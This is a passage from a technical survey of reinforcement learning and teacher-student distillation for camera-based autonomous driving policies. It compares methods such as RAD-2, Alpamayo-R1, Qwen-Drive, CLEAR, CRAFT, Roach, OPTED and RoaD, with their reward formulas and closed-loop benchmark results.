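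A car can stray up to two metres from the human driver's path, which is enough to practise correcting a drift within a lane or slightly over its edge. A car that moves sideways as far as it can at each decision reaches the limit in three decisions. A full lane change takes about 3.5 m, so the policy can complete one only where the human did. If the human waited behind a delivery van, the policy can't learn to drive around it, even if the next lane is empty.

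No such limit applies along the path. The car can brake earlier than the human driver or fall 20 m behind, and its cameras will still be near places that the recording car photographed. The policy therefore has much more freedom to learn about speed than about steering, and the results fit this pattern. Compared with imitation alone, the 4:1 mixture reduced collisions with moving road users from about 71 scenes to 27. The number of scenes in which the car strayed more than 2 m from the path did not fall (13 with imitation alone, 14 with the mixture). Drives that avoid a collision last longer, which gives the car more time to go off course and may hide some improvement, but the evidence for better steering recovery is weak.

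Training a policy only to return to the human path may also be too limiting. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) used Gaussian splatting to place cars up to 2 m to the side of a recorded path and up to 20 m along it. They then trained planners on two kinds of correction: human-like paths back to the recorded car's later position, and paths from a rule-based planner with privileged input, which could choose a different route. As they added simulated scenes, every planner they tested levelled off earlier and at a lower score with the first kind than with the second. RAD's position and heading penalties also pull the car back to one recorded path, so it may have the same limitation.

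Other road users in RAD repeat their logged movements and don't react to the policy, as was the case for BC-SAC. SimScale gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A large planner scored 46.7 with 120,000 simulated scenes in which other vehicles reacted, and 45.6 with 141,000 scenes in which they were replayed, so reacting vehicles led to a slightly higher score with less data.

Although RAD's test scenes were not used in its reinforcement learning, they come from the same collection of recordings and the same kind of dense traffic. They test whether its driving carries over to other streets, but include few if any new conditions. Gao and colleagues also say that their simulator renders some things badly, including poorly lit streets and pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk.

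### RAD-2 and the ranking of proposed paths

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) is a successor that plans whole paths again. A single reward for a drive gives little information about which of the many points on a path should change, so RAD-2 divides the task between two networks. A diffusion model, the generator, first learns from about 50,000 hours of human driving to propose a varied set of paths, normally 32 at a time. A second network, the discriminator, scores each path from 0 to 1, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning trains the discriminator, which has to produce only one number per path.

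The training method is a variant of GRPO in which each group consists of whole drives from the same starting situation. The car follows each chosen path for eight simulation steps before choosing again. If it switched at every step, it would be hard to tell which choice led to a good or bad result.

RAD-2 no longer penalises the car for leaving the human path. Its safety reward depends on the most dangerous moment of the drive:

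$$r_{\text{safety}}=\min_t\,(T_t-T_{\max}),$$

where $T_t$ is the time until the car would hit something if it continued as projected, up to a maximum of $T_{\max}$. If $T_{\max}$ were four seconds and the closest call came one second before impact, the reward would be −3, however safe the rest of the drive was. A second reward encourages the car to cover between 105% and 110% of a reference distance taken from the human drive, which corrects RAD's lack of an incentive to move.

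Training also improves the generator, but only in its choice of speed. It shortens the distance covered along the planned path when a collision is close, and lengthens that distance when the car is falling behind and has room ahead. The generator then learns to imitate the adjusted path. The shape of the path stays the same, so this training can't add steering manoeuvres that the generator doesn't already propose.

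### Moving the map instead of rendering images

RAD-2 also avoids rendering images during most of its training. Its perception network turns the camera images into an overhead grid of numbers that represents the surroundings. The BEV-Warp (bird's-eye view warp) simulator takes this grid from the recording, then shifts and rotates it to match the simulated car's position. If the simulated car is 2 m to the left of the recorded one, everything around it moves 2 m to the right. Pomerleau did something similar with ALVINN's camera images, but an overhead map is easier to shift correctly because nearby and distant objects move by the same amount.

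Gao and colleagues show one example in which the detected vehicles and lanes still line up after a shift of 10.7 m forwards and 2.4 m sideways. However, the grid contains only what the recording car's sensors detected. A cyclist hidden behind a van in the recording stays hidden even when the simulated car reaches a position with a clear view. Other traffic follows the recording. The method also works only for policies that use such a grid.

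In 512 difficult scenes in BEV-Warp, RAD-2 collided 56% less often than ResAD, the imitation-only diffusion planner on which it bases its generator. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 53.3% to 23.4%, and the share with a collision that was the policy's fault fell from 26.4% to 9.2%. In a separate set of scenes chosen to test efficiency, the share in which the car covered the full reference distance rose from 51.6% to 73.6%, so RAD-2 did not become safer by driving more slowly.

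RAD-2's improvement over the original RAD is much smaller. In 256 reconstructed scenes with rendered images, RAD collided in 28.1% and RAD-2 in 25.0%, a difference of about eight scenes. RAD's collision rate is three times as high here as in its own test, so these figures depend strongly on the choice of scenes.

Imitation made RAD safer, but in RAD-2's generator it mainly improved progress while making driving less safe. In BEV-Warp, adjusting only the generator's speeds reduced the collision rate from 53.3% to 28.7%, but fewer cars covered the full distance. Adding further imitation restored their progress but raised the collision rate to 40.3%. The rate fell to 23.4% only when the trained discriminator chose among the paths.

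Gao and colleagues also drove RAD-2 in a real car in city traffic and report that it felt safer and smoother. Neither the paper nor the project page's section on these drives gives the distance covered or how often a safety driver had to intervene. The road test shows that the policy can control a real car, but without these figures it does not show that the reduction in simulated collisions carries over to the road.

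## Rewards added to vision-language driving models (Alpamayo, Qwen-Drive)

RAD and RAD-2 learned to drive from driving data alone. A vision-language-action model also draws on its pretraining with images and text, and it may write out its reasoning before it plans a path. Reinforcement learning can then reward this reasoning as well as the driving. But the model can also make a new kind of error, writing that the car should stop and then planning a path that keeps going.

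### Imitating paths and explanations

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind. Its inputs are recent images from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and the car's recent motion. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead has stopped. A smaller network, the action expert, takes Cosmos-Reason's internal state as input and outputs acceleration and steering curvature for about the next six seconds. The action expert uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion that turns random numbers into a plan in a few steps. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the explanation.

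Imitation has two stages. Cosmos-Reason first learns to predict human driving from 80,000 hours of recordings in 25 countries. NVIDIA converts each recorded path into 128 tokens, the units language models read and write, so that text and motion form one sequence. The model then trains on 700,000 video segments that pair the driver's path with a written explanation. Human annotators, or language models such as GPT-5, pick the driver's decision from a fixed list and name what caused it. They may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. A labeller who used the whole clip could cite a pedestrian who had not yet appeared, which would teach the model to invent causes.

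If $o$ is the observation, $c$ the labelled explanation and $a$ the recorded path, the second stage minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(c\mid o)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,c)\big].$$

The second term shows how the path can fail to match the explanation. In training, the model predicts the path given the labelled explanation, but on the road it predicts the path given the explanation it has just written. A similar mismatch between training and driving makes a cloned car drift, but here it occurs within a single plan. The path can also often be predicted from the images alone, so the loss can be low even if the path doesn't depend on the explanation. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the imitation-trained model wrote that the car should slow down, stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

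### Rewarding the explanation, the path and their agreement

In post-training, the model produces several pairs of explanation and path for each recorded scene. A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, compares each explanation with the labelled one and grades it from 0 to 5. A separate consistency reward is based on whether the explanation matches the path. Software translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The pair earns 1 if the explanation and path agree on both speed and steering, even if the decision is wrong, and 0 if they disagree on either or the software can't interpret the text.

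The last reward concerns the path alone. Written as a sum of penalties, it is

$$r_{\text{path}}=-\lambda_1\lVert x-x^{*}\rVert^2-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]-\lambda_3\,J(x),$$

where $x$ is the planned path, $x^{*}$ is the recorded one and $J$ measures abrupt changes in acceleration. The first penalty keeps the demonstrations in the objective.

NVIDIA uses a variant of GRPO that gives output $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

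$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\beta A_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta A_j)},\qquad A_i=r_i-\bar r,$$

and trains the model to make each output more likely according to its weight. With $\beta=2$ and two outputs that earn 1 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The update therefore resembles behaviour cloning, with the model's own best outputs as the demonstrations. The variant keeps GRPO's penalty for departing from the imitation-trained model.

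NVIDIA tested the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In the table, a close encounter means the planned path comes too near another road user.

| Training | Displacement error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
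| + reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanation improved the explanations but made them match the path less well. Adding the consistency reward corrected this and also brought the path closer to the human one, although neither reward measures that distance. Close encounters fell sharply only with the safety reward. The gains in reasoning and consistency are weaker evidence because NVIDIA measured them with the same grader and matching rule it used to compute the rewards.

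### Separating rewards from explanations and model size

All of these figures are open loop. The closed-loop results in *Alpamayo-R1* compare the model with explanations to a version that learned from the same clips without them. With explanations, the share of 75 difficult AlpaSim scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, a difference of four or five scenarios. The share with a close encounter fell from 4% to 3%, or about one scenario. The AlpaSim score, the average distance in kilometres between such events, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. When encounters in which another car came up from behind are excluded, it rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. NVIDIA attributes these gains to the explanations, and the paper has no closed-loop comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning.

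Explanations also improved open-loop accuracy, especially in difficult scenes. When the model proposed six paths, the best was on average 0.868 m from the recorded one, compared with 0.994 m without explanations. In a separate experiment with general-purpose backbones and shorter training, increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters had a similar effect, reducing this error by 11%.

The largest closed-loop difference came from how the model produces its path. With flow matching, the at-fault AlpaSim score was 1.27, compared with 0.59 for a version that predicted the path token by token. The share of paths with comfortable acceleration rose from 44% to 97%. Someone comparing Alpamayo-R1 with an older planner could easily attribute this improvement to reasoning or rewards.

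NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets, where it drove without human intervention. The paper shows it waiting at a red light and then turning. It concludes that the gains in simulation carried over to the road, but it doesn't report the distance driven or compare the model with a version without explanations. The test therefore shows only that the model can run in real time and handle some city driving.

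### Alpamayo 1.5 and the influence of written reasoning

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 keeps the same architecture but has a stronger backbone, more training data and reinforcement learning meant to make its actions follow its reasoning. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the backbone as Cosmos-Reason2 and lists the training data as 80,000 hours of driving and 3 million explanations. That is the same amount of driving as in the R1 paper and about four times as many explanations.

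Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested whether the model's explanations influence its driving. They replaced the model's text with their own and left every other input unchanged. As a control, they passed the model's own text through the same procedure, which changed nothing. On an empty road in CARLA, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 cover 20.1 m less (about a third of the route) in 5.9 seconds. When they measured single plans, the effect was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5.

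The difference is credited to reinforcement learning, but the backbone and the data changed too. CARLA's images are unlike anything in Alpamayo's training data, which may make the model rely more on text than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured effects as upper bounds.

Their results for ORION, another vision-language-action model, show that a model's text can match its actions even when the meaning of the text has no effect on them. ORION's text matched its actions more often than Alpamayo's did. Inserting one of ORION's explanations at every step shortened the planned distance by an average of 0.437 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 m. A reward that only checks agreement, like the one in *Alpamayo-R1*, could not detect this problem.

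A strong link between text and action also means that a false explanation can stop the car. On a second empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it did not finish in any of four attempts. With a substituted instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

### Qwen-Drive before and after reinforcement learning

Qwen-Drive-1.0 comes closer to isolating the effect of rewards. It combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with a planner of about 1.1 billion parameters. The planner first learned by imitation from 2.83 million recorded examples, about a quarter of which included an explanation. Reinforcement learning then changed only the planner, so the versions before and after it have the same size, perception and ability to write explanations.

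For each recorded scene, the vision-language model writes eight explanations and the planner produces a path for each. Flow matching normally gives the same path every time it starts from the same random numbers, so reinforcement learning has no probabilities to adjust. Zhou and colleagues therefore add noise in the last three of the ten flow-matching steps. They use only noise that varies smoothly along the path, because independent noise at every point would make the path jitter without changing the manoeuvre. Each noisy step moves the points by roughly 1.7 m along the road and 0.26 m sideways.

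About half of the 30,000 scenes come from NAVSIM, where the reward is

$$R=\text{PDMS}+2\cdot\frac{2-\text{ADE}}{10}.$$

PDMS is NAVSIM's score, here from 0 to 1, and ADE is the displacement error in metres. Each extra metre of displacement error lowers the reward by 0.2, a fifth of the PDMS range. In most of the other scenes, the reward depends only on closeness to the recorded path. In the remaining 479, it also depends on human ratings of several possible paths.

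Zhou and colleagues then ran both versions and the two Alpamayo models in 916 closed-loop AlpaSim scenarios. Progress measures how much of the scenario the car completed. The at-fault columns include only encounters that the car caused.

| Model | Close encounters (all / at fault) | Off road | Progress | AlpaSim score (all / at fault) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive, imitation | 38% / 12% | 24% | 54% | 0.16 / 0.27 |
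| Qwen-Drive, after rewards | 41% / 11% | 12% | 48% | 0.16 / 0.37 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 19% / 6% | 17% | 67% | 0.36 / 0.58 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 37% / 11% | 16% | 59% | 0.23 / 0.45 |

Reinforcement learning halved the number of scenarios in which the car left the road, from about 220 to 110. Shorter drives explain only a small part of this improvement, because road departures still fell by 44% relative to progress.

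Close encounters that the car did not cause rose from 26% to 30%, which cancelled out the gain in the overall score. The slower driving probably explains the rise, because AlpaSim uses log replay, as BC-SAC's tests did, so other vehicles do not react when the car slows down. The at-fault score has the opposite weakness, because a car that hardly moves can still score well. DriveWAM, another model in the comparison, scored 0.53 with only 35% progress, and Zhou and colleagues observed that it often stood still.

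Alpamayo 1.5 did worse than Alpamayo-R1 on every measure except road departures, although its open-loop displacement error was smaller. Explanations that influence the path more evidently do not guarantee safer driving. In KE:SAI's own AlpaSim tests, its much smaller imitation-only policy also outscored both Alpamayo models.

### Scoring one plan or rewarding a whole drive

On NAVSIM, the same reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 88.2 to 90.7 out of 100, while conditioning on explanations had added only 0.4 points. The progress component rose from 82.4 to 84.8, but in AlpaSim progress fell. Zhou and colleagues warn that, near the top of the NAVSIM scale, further gains may increasingly come from the model adapting to the scoring formula.

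The two tests can give conflicting results because Qwen-Drive's rewards apply to a single plan that starts from the recorded driver's position. If the plan drifts towards the kerb, its score drops, but training never continues from beside the kerb. Such a reward can lower the error rate $\epsilon$ in Ross and Bagnell's bound, but the policy gets no practice in recovering from an error. The halved road-departure rate shows that making fewer or smaller first errors can still help a great deal. Alpamayo-R1's post-training has the same limit because it also scores plans on recorded scenes.

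Training with a reward for a full closed-loop drive gives the policy practice in recovery, so it can directly reduce policy-induced shift. Recorded data may be more useful for novel conditions. Scoring a plan requires no new camera images, so training can use ordinary recordings from thousands of real places, whereas a camera-based policy can drive in closed loop only where somebody has built or reconstructed the surroundings.

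### CLEAR: correcting the imitated plan

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) reward complete drives in CARLA. They first train a vision-language-action model with about a billion parameters to imitate 3.1 million recorded samples. They then freeze the model, switch off its text output, and train a small policy to correct its plan.

The imitated plan supplies a sideways position $\hat y_i$ at each of four fixed distances ahead, and a target speed $\hat v$. The new policy receives the model's internal features together with these five numbers, and outputs a correction to each:

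$$y_i=\mathrm{clip}(\hat y_i+\Delta y_i),\qquad v=\mathrm{clip}(\hat v+\Delta v).$$

If the imitated plan is good, the policy only has to learn corrections near zero. If the plan heads for a stopped car at 8 m/s, a speed correction of −8 stops the car without relearning how to follow the road. A conventional controller turns the result into steering, throttle and braking. PPO trains the corrections with the reward

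$$r_t=\mathrm{RC}_t\prod p_t-P,$$

where $\mathrm{RC}_t$ is progress along the route, the factors $p_t$ reduce it for minor faults, and $P$ is a penalty for serious ones, such as a collision or running a red light, which end the drive.

Shi and colleagues ran 64 copies of the CARLA simulator on older graphics processors and kept the model on eight newer ones, because the simulator and the model had competed for memory. Training took about six days. They tested the model on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of 1–2 km, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations.

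| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.4 | 0% | 21% |
| 10 million steps | 12.7 | 0% | 17% |
| 40 million steps | 25.3 | 14% | 33% |
| 100 million steps | 39.9 | 25% | 47% |
| 100 million steps, direct control | 33.9 | 19% | 39% |

The shortest run left the model worse than imitation alone. Shi and colleagues attribute this to small training batches, but they increased the batch size and the number of steps together, so the results don't show how much each mattered. In the last row, the policy outputs steering and throttle directly instead of correcting the imitated plan. It succeeded on seven routes, versus nine for the full method. This suggests that keeping the imitated plan helps, though less than the amount of training does.

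On Bench2Drive, whose routes average 150 m, the gain almost disappears. CLEAR succeeded on 68.2% of routes, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo with the same backbone, a difference of two routes out of 220. One likely reason is that errors have less time to compound on a short route, although Longest6 also has denser hazards. CLEAR was better than SimLingo at overtaking and giving way but worse in situations involving traffic signs, where its success rate was 67.9% compared with SimLingo's 82.5%. Shi and colleagues do not explain this drop. They leave the transfer from CARLA to real cars for future work.

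### CRAFT: checking estimated outcomes against real ones

Collisions are rare in a full drive, and the policy discovers the outcome only of the path it actually followed. A quick estimate can score every candidate path at every moment, but other drivers may not behave as the estimate assumes. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, combine the two signals. They split the true advantage of a path $\tau$ in situation $s$ into

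$$A(s,\tau)=\Phi(s,\tau)+\Delta(s,\tau),$$

where $\Phi$ is the estimate and $\Delta$ is its error. Suppose the estimate gives a lane change +1 because it assumes that the car behind will slow down. If the car behind doesn't, and the true advantage is −1, then $\Delta$ is −2.

The policy drives in closed loop in CARLA, so it encounters situations caused by its own errors. In each situation, CRAFT predicts the outcomes of a group of candidate paths, scores them for safety, progress and rule compliance, and normalises the scores as in GRPO. All candidates contribute to the update, including those the car never follows.

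Learning the remaining error from real outcomes is easier than learning the whole advantage if the estimate is good enough. Chen and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ varies less between paths than $A$ does whenever

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,\Phi)>\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\Phi).$$

The estimate can therefore be biased, as long as it tends to rise and fall with the true advantage. In practice, CRAFT approximates $\Delta$ with rewards based on collisions and traffic violations in the simulator, and limits the influence of any single bad event. Another loss term keeps the policy close to a slowly updated average of its own weights. This average starts as the imitation-trained model, so the term protects the policy's existing skills.

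Chen and colleagues applied CRAFT to three kinds of driving policy, including MindDrive, the vision-language-action model of Fu and colleagues. CRAFT raised MindDrive's success rate on Bench2Drive from 40.5% to 46.4%, while PPO raised it to 42.7% and GRPO to 43.2%. These rates can't be compared with the higher ones Fu and colleagues reported, because Chen and colleagues changed some scenarios and parts of the test protocol. CRAFT also led on the other two policies, although it beat GRPO by only one route on HiP-AD, initially the strongest of the three.

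On SparseDriveV2, which chooses from a fixed set of paths, staying close to the averaged policy raised the success rate from 45.5% to 46.4%. Adding the estimated outcomes raised it to 48.2%, and adding the real events raised it to 50.5%. PPO, which learns only from real outcomes, reached 49.1%, so the estimates may contribute less than this order of additions suggests. In one scene with a crossing pedestrian, the original policy strongly favoured accelerating into a left turn. PPO left that preference almost unchanged, GRPO made braking a secondary option, and CRAFT made braking the most likely choice.

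SparseDriveV2 improved most when it was trained on the kind of scenarios it was tested on. Training and testing it on Bench2Drive raised its driving score by 4.67 points. The same training raised its Longest6 v2 score by 2.18 points but did not increase the number of routes it completed successfully. Training on scenarios from one town in LEAD's collection raised the Bench2Drive score by only 0.58 points, and the car completed slightly less of each route. Chen and colleagues interpret this as more cautious driving in unfamiliar scenarios.

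## A reinforcement-learned teacher for a camera-based student (Roach, OPTED)

Trial and error takes a lot of compute for a camera-based policy such as CLEAR because new images have to be rendered after every action. A less compute-intensive approach reverses the usual order of imitation and reinforcement learning. A teacher with privileged input first learns to drive by trial and error without camera images, and a student with only cameras then learns to imitate it. Researchers call this transfer distillation. The teacher can also provide the labels that DAgger needs.

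### Roach and its richer targets

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) introduced Roach, a coach for CARLA. Its input is a stack of overhead images, drawn from exact simulator data, that show the road, the route, lane lines, traffic lights, stop signs, and the recent positions of vehicles and pedestrians. Roach learned from scratch with PPO, without demonstrations, in 10 million steps, which took about a week on a single-GPU machine.

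With basic PPO, the coach got stuck standing still. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a loss that applies to the last ten seconds before a failure. If the failure was a collision or a red-light violation, the loss shifts the coach's choices in those seconds towards braking, and if the car was blocked, towards accelerating. RAD's auxiliary objectives later used similar hand-written guidance.

The student uses the camera-based CILRS architecture. It first learns from recordings of the coach's driving, then trains for five rounds of DAgger with the coach as the expert.

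A rule-based expert supplies only an action for each situation, but a neural network can supply more. Roach outputs a probability distribution $\hat\pi$ over steering and acceleration, and the student's distribution $\pi$ can learn to match it by minimising

$$L_K=\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big),$$

where $x$ is the coach's overhead view and $o$ is what the student observes. On an empty road, the coach might spread its probability over a range of speeds, while behind a stopped car nearly all of it would fall on braking. The distribution therefore also conveys how much precision the situation requires.

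The student can also learn to reproduce the 256 features that Roach uses to summarise a scene before choosing an action. These features do not depend on the weather or on how buildings look, because the overhead pictures show neither. The student can also learn to predict Roach's value estimate, which indicates how dangerous a situation is. In the experiments, predicting this estimate sped up learning only when the student also learned to reproduce the features.

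### The student in a new town

Zhang and colleagues trained students in Town 1 and tested them in Town 2 with new weather and busy traffic. They compared Roach with an improved version of Autopilot, CARLA's rule-based driver.

| Driver | Success rate | Driving score | Red lights run per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of Autopilot, actions only | 31% | 43 | 3.33 |
| Student of Roach, actions only | 57% | 66 | 1.40 |
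| Student of Roach, action distributions | 74% | 79 | 0.68 |
| Student of Roach, distributions and features | 87% | 88 | 0.61 |
| Autopilot itself | 91% | 79 | 1.93 |
| Roach itself | 95% | 96 | 0.16 |

The best student had a higher driving score than Autopilot, mainly because Autopilot often waited too long at junctions and missed the green light. All the students went through the same DAgger procedure, so the rise from 57% to 87% is unlikely to come from extra practice in recovery. The richer targets evidently helped the student handle unfamiliar streets and weather.

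A rendering fault widened the gap between the two teachers' students in the new weather. This version of CARLA drew puddles incorrectly, and reflections in them often made Autopilot's student stop. But the gap was also large in the new town with familiar weather. In dense traffic there, Roach's best student succeeded on 78% of routes and Autopilot's student on 32%, although both teachers succeeded on 83%. In the training town and weather, the two students performed about equally well.

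Town 2 was new to the students but not to Roach, which had trained in six towns, including that one, so Roach's score there does not measure generalisation.

### OPTED: trial and error without images

Roach and its student share one simulator, and the student learns to drive from scratch. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, use separate simulators and start with camera-based policies that have already learned from human driving. (*DriveZero* (2026) also distils a PPO teacher, but its student uses no human driving as a target.)

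OPTED's teacher trains in PufferDrive, a simulator that represents a street only as map lines and boxes for road users. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t=\mathbb{1}_{\text{lane}}\,\Delta C_t+w_g\mathbb{1}_{\text{goal}}-w_c\mathbb{1}_{\text{collision}}-w_o\mathbb{1}_{\text{off-road}}.$$

$C_t$ is the largest fraction of the route completed so far, and $\Delta C_t$ is its increase since the previous step. On a 200 m route, 2 m of new progress earns 0.01, but only if the car is close to a lane's centre and roughly aligned with it. The weights $w$ set the sizes of the two penalties and of a small bonus for reaching intermediate goals. The drive continues after a collision or road departure, so the teacher also learns to get back onto the road, a skill it will need because the student will lead it into such positions.

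The teacher first trains for 2 billion steps on street layouts and traffic from Waymo's public data, which takes about a day on one graphics processor. It then trains for another 500 million steps to adapt to AlpaSim's scenes, after which its weights stay fixed.

Da Col and colleagues applied OPTED to two students, LTFv6, a camera-only version of the TransFuser model, and VaVAM, which plans using the features of a video model. Both output a path as a series of points half a second apart. The student drives in AlpaSim with rendered images. At each moment, OPTED copies the positions of the car and the traffic into PufferDrive and lets the teacher drive on from there. The teacher's path becomes the target $w^*$ for the student's path $w$, and training minimises

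$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\alpha_k\lVert w_k-w_k^{*}\rVert_1,$$

where $H$ is the number of points and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds the forward and sideways errors. The weights $\alpha_k$ emphasise the part of the path that the car's controller uses.

Suppose the student has drifted 0.8 m to the right of the lane centre at 10 m/s and plans to continue straight. From the same position, the teacher steers back towards the centre, and after 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds it is 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 m to the left of the student's planned path. If the forward distances agree and every weight is 1, these four points add 2.0 m to the loss. The update shifts the student's planned points to the left for that camera image.

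During a drive, the student follows its own plan rather than the teacher's path. It may drift a full metre off centre, where the teacher supplies another correction. After 32 drives, training updates the student and the next drives begin. If the student now corrects its course earlier, it drifts less in the new drives, which gradually replace the old ones in a buffer of the latest 512. As in the DAgger bound, the method can only help where the teacher can still recover from the student's mistake.

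This process changes only the planning layers and keeps the image-processing layers fixed so that the student does not adapt to flaws in the rendered images.

### RoaD and corrections from the human recording

*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method that needs no teacher because it takes its corrections from the recorded human. The policy proposes 64 paths at each step, and the car follows the one closest to the human's. If that path is more than 3 m from the human's on average, a recovery mode blends it into the human path. The finished drive becomes a new demonstration, which shows the policy driving well from positions close to those it would reach by itself.

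Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model in 920 AlpaSim scenes. RoaD raised the average distance between incidents from 0.44 to 0.63 km and cut the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 5.3% to 2.4%. Cloning the human drives with re-rendered images raised the distance to only 0.50 km, so most of the gain did not come from getting used to the simulator's images. RoaD without its recovery mode also reached only 0.50 km.

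RoaD assumes that the human's path is still a good choice after the policy has left it. This assumption can fail when timing matters. If the human crossed a junction just before another car arrived and the policy gets there a second later, the human's path may lead into that car. OPTED's teacher plans from the policy's actual position and the current traffic, so it can wait for the other car to pass.

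### The scene scores and the 9.5-fold gain

Da Col and colleagues compared OPTED with both alternatives on 441 AlpaSim scenes that they had kept out of training. AlpaSim's scene score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-f_i)\,\min\!\left(\frac{p_i}{0.8},\,1\right).$$

$N$ is the number of scenes, and $p_i$ is the fraction of the recorded route that the car covers in scene $i$. The failure indicator $f_i$ is 1 if the car causes a collision or leaves either the road or a 4 m corridor around the human's path. A car that covers 60% of the route without failing scores 75%, and a car that fails scores 0.

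In the table, displacement means displacement error over three seconds. All three kinds of further training used the same 1,669 scenes for the same number of passes.

| Training | TransFuser: score | At-fault collisions | Displacement | VaVAM: score | At-fault collisions | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 26.5 | 10.2% | 4.34 m | 3.9 | 18.6% | 6.78 m |
| + cloning | 12.8 | 26.0% | 0.60 m | 25.2 | 12.8% | 4.43 m |
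| + RoaD's recovery mode | 32.9 | 17.1% | 0.75 m | 30.7 | 11.0% | 4.92 m |
| + OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4% | 1.67 m | 37.1 | 13.5% | 6.20 m |

OPTED multiplied VaVAM's score by 9.5, but most of this gain does not depend on the teacher. The released VaVAM model had not trained on AlpaSim's rendered images and had trained on little fast driving. Fewer than 1% of the scenes in its planning data exceeded 50 km/h, compared with 22% in the AlpaSim data. Cloning human drives from the new scenes fixed much of this and raised the score to 25.2, which accounts for 21.3 of the 33.2 points gained. OPTED's score is about 1.5 times the cloning score and 1.2 times RoaD's.

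Even the comparison with RoaD covers only part of that method. Both students output a single path rather than 64 candidates to choose from, so Da Col and colleagues could use only RoaD's recovery mode.

VaVAM's score also depended heavily on the controller that turns its planned path into steering and braking. The model does not receive the car's speed, so it often planned paths that were too slow for a car already on a highway. Following them would have required impossible braking, which the controller turned into swerves. Limiting combined braking and cornering raised the OPTED-trained model's score from 37.1 to 50.6 without further training. This 13.5-point gain is larger than OPTED's 11.9-point lead over cloning.

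For TransFuser, the same cloning more than halved the score, even though the planned paths moved much closer to the human ones. TransFuser receives the car's speed and acceleration, so the copycat problem is one possible explanation. OPTED scored three times as high as cloning, which is stronger evidence for closed-loop training than the 9.5-fold gain.

The improvement carried over to the private scenes of the AlpaSim challenge, where TransFuser's score rose from 25.1 to 32.2 and VaVAM's from 6.7 to 35.8. These values may have changed, because in October 2026, after OPTED's publication, NVIDIA fixed a fault that had wrongly counted some drives as corridor failures and re-evaluated the official results.

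### More scenes with collisions

TransFuser caused a collision in 23.4% of scenes after OPTED, up from 10.2%. Da Col and colleagues point out that these figures ignore distance, because a scene's statistics stop at the first failure and a policy that soon leaves the road has little chance to hit anything. They report that TransFuser drove about as far between collisions as before, while road departures nearly halved. On this evidence, OPTED made the model better at staying on the road but no better at avoiding other road users.

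RoaD's recovery mode led to fewer scenes with collisions on both models. With it, TransFuser also drove almost as far between infractions (collisions or road departures) as it did with OPTED, 0.42 km compared with 0.43 km. OPTED's higher score on TransFuser therefore seems to come more from better progress and fewer corridor exits than from safer driving.

OPTED's paths were also further from the human ones than the cloned policies' paths were, at 1.67 m compared with 0.60 m for TransFuser. This is expected, because the targets come from a teacher that learned from rewards. The larger displacement does not necessarily mean worse driving.

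More recent results on AlpaSim show a similar split between steering and collisions. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, using a rule-based teacher that labels the situations the student gets into. The teacher uses a map to supply a path back to the lane, but its labels never call for slowing down. On 433 scenes, the adapted model scored 0.907 out of 1, compared with 0.774 for a TransFuser model that the challenge organisers had trained in AlpaSim. These scores are not directly comparable with OPTED's because the scenes differ.

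Closed-loop training reduced the number of scenes Lao Siji failed because of steering from 56 to 16, but at-fault front collisions stayed at 15. When Gao and colleagues removed a hand-written rule for keeping a safe distance, front collisions rose to 76. A teacher evidently does not need reinforcement learning to improve steering. The teacher gave no braking targets, so these experiments did not test whether students can learn braking this way. The challenge entry *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) also lost most of its points in early tests to at-fault collisions, mainly with slow or stationary vehicles ahead, and its developers added a separate emergency brake.

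### The comparison with direct reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on the camera-based students would have taken too many rendered drives, so Da Col and colleagues compared the two approaches in PufferDrive, where the student has the same input as the teacher. Both approaches started from the same cloned policy, which scored 68.2.

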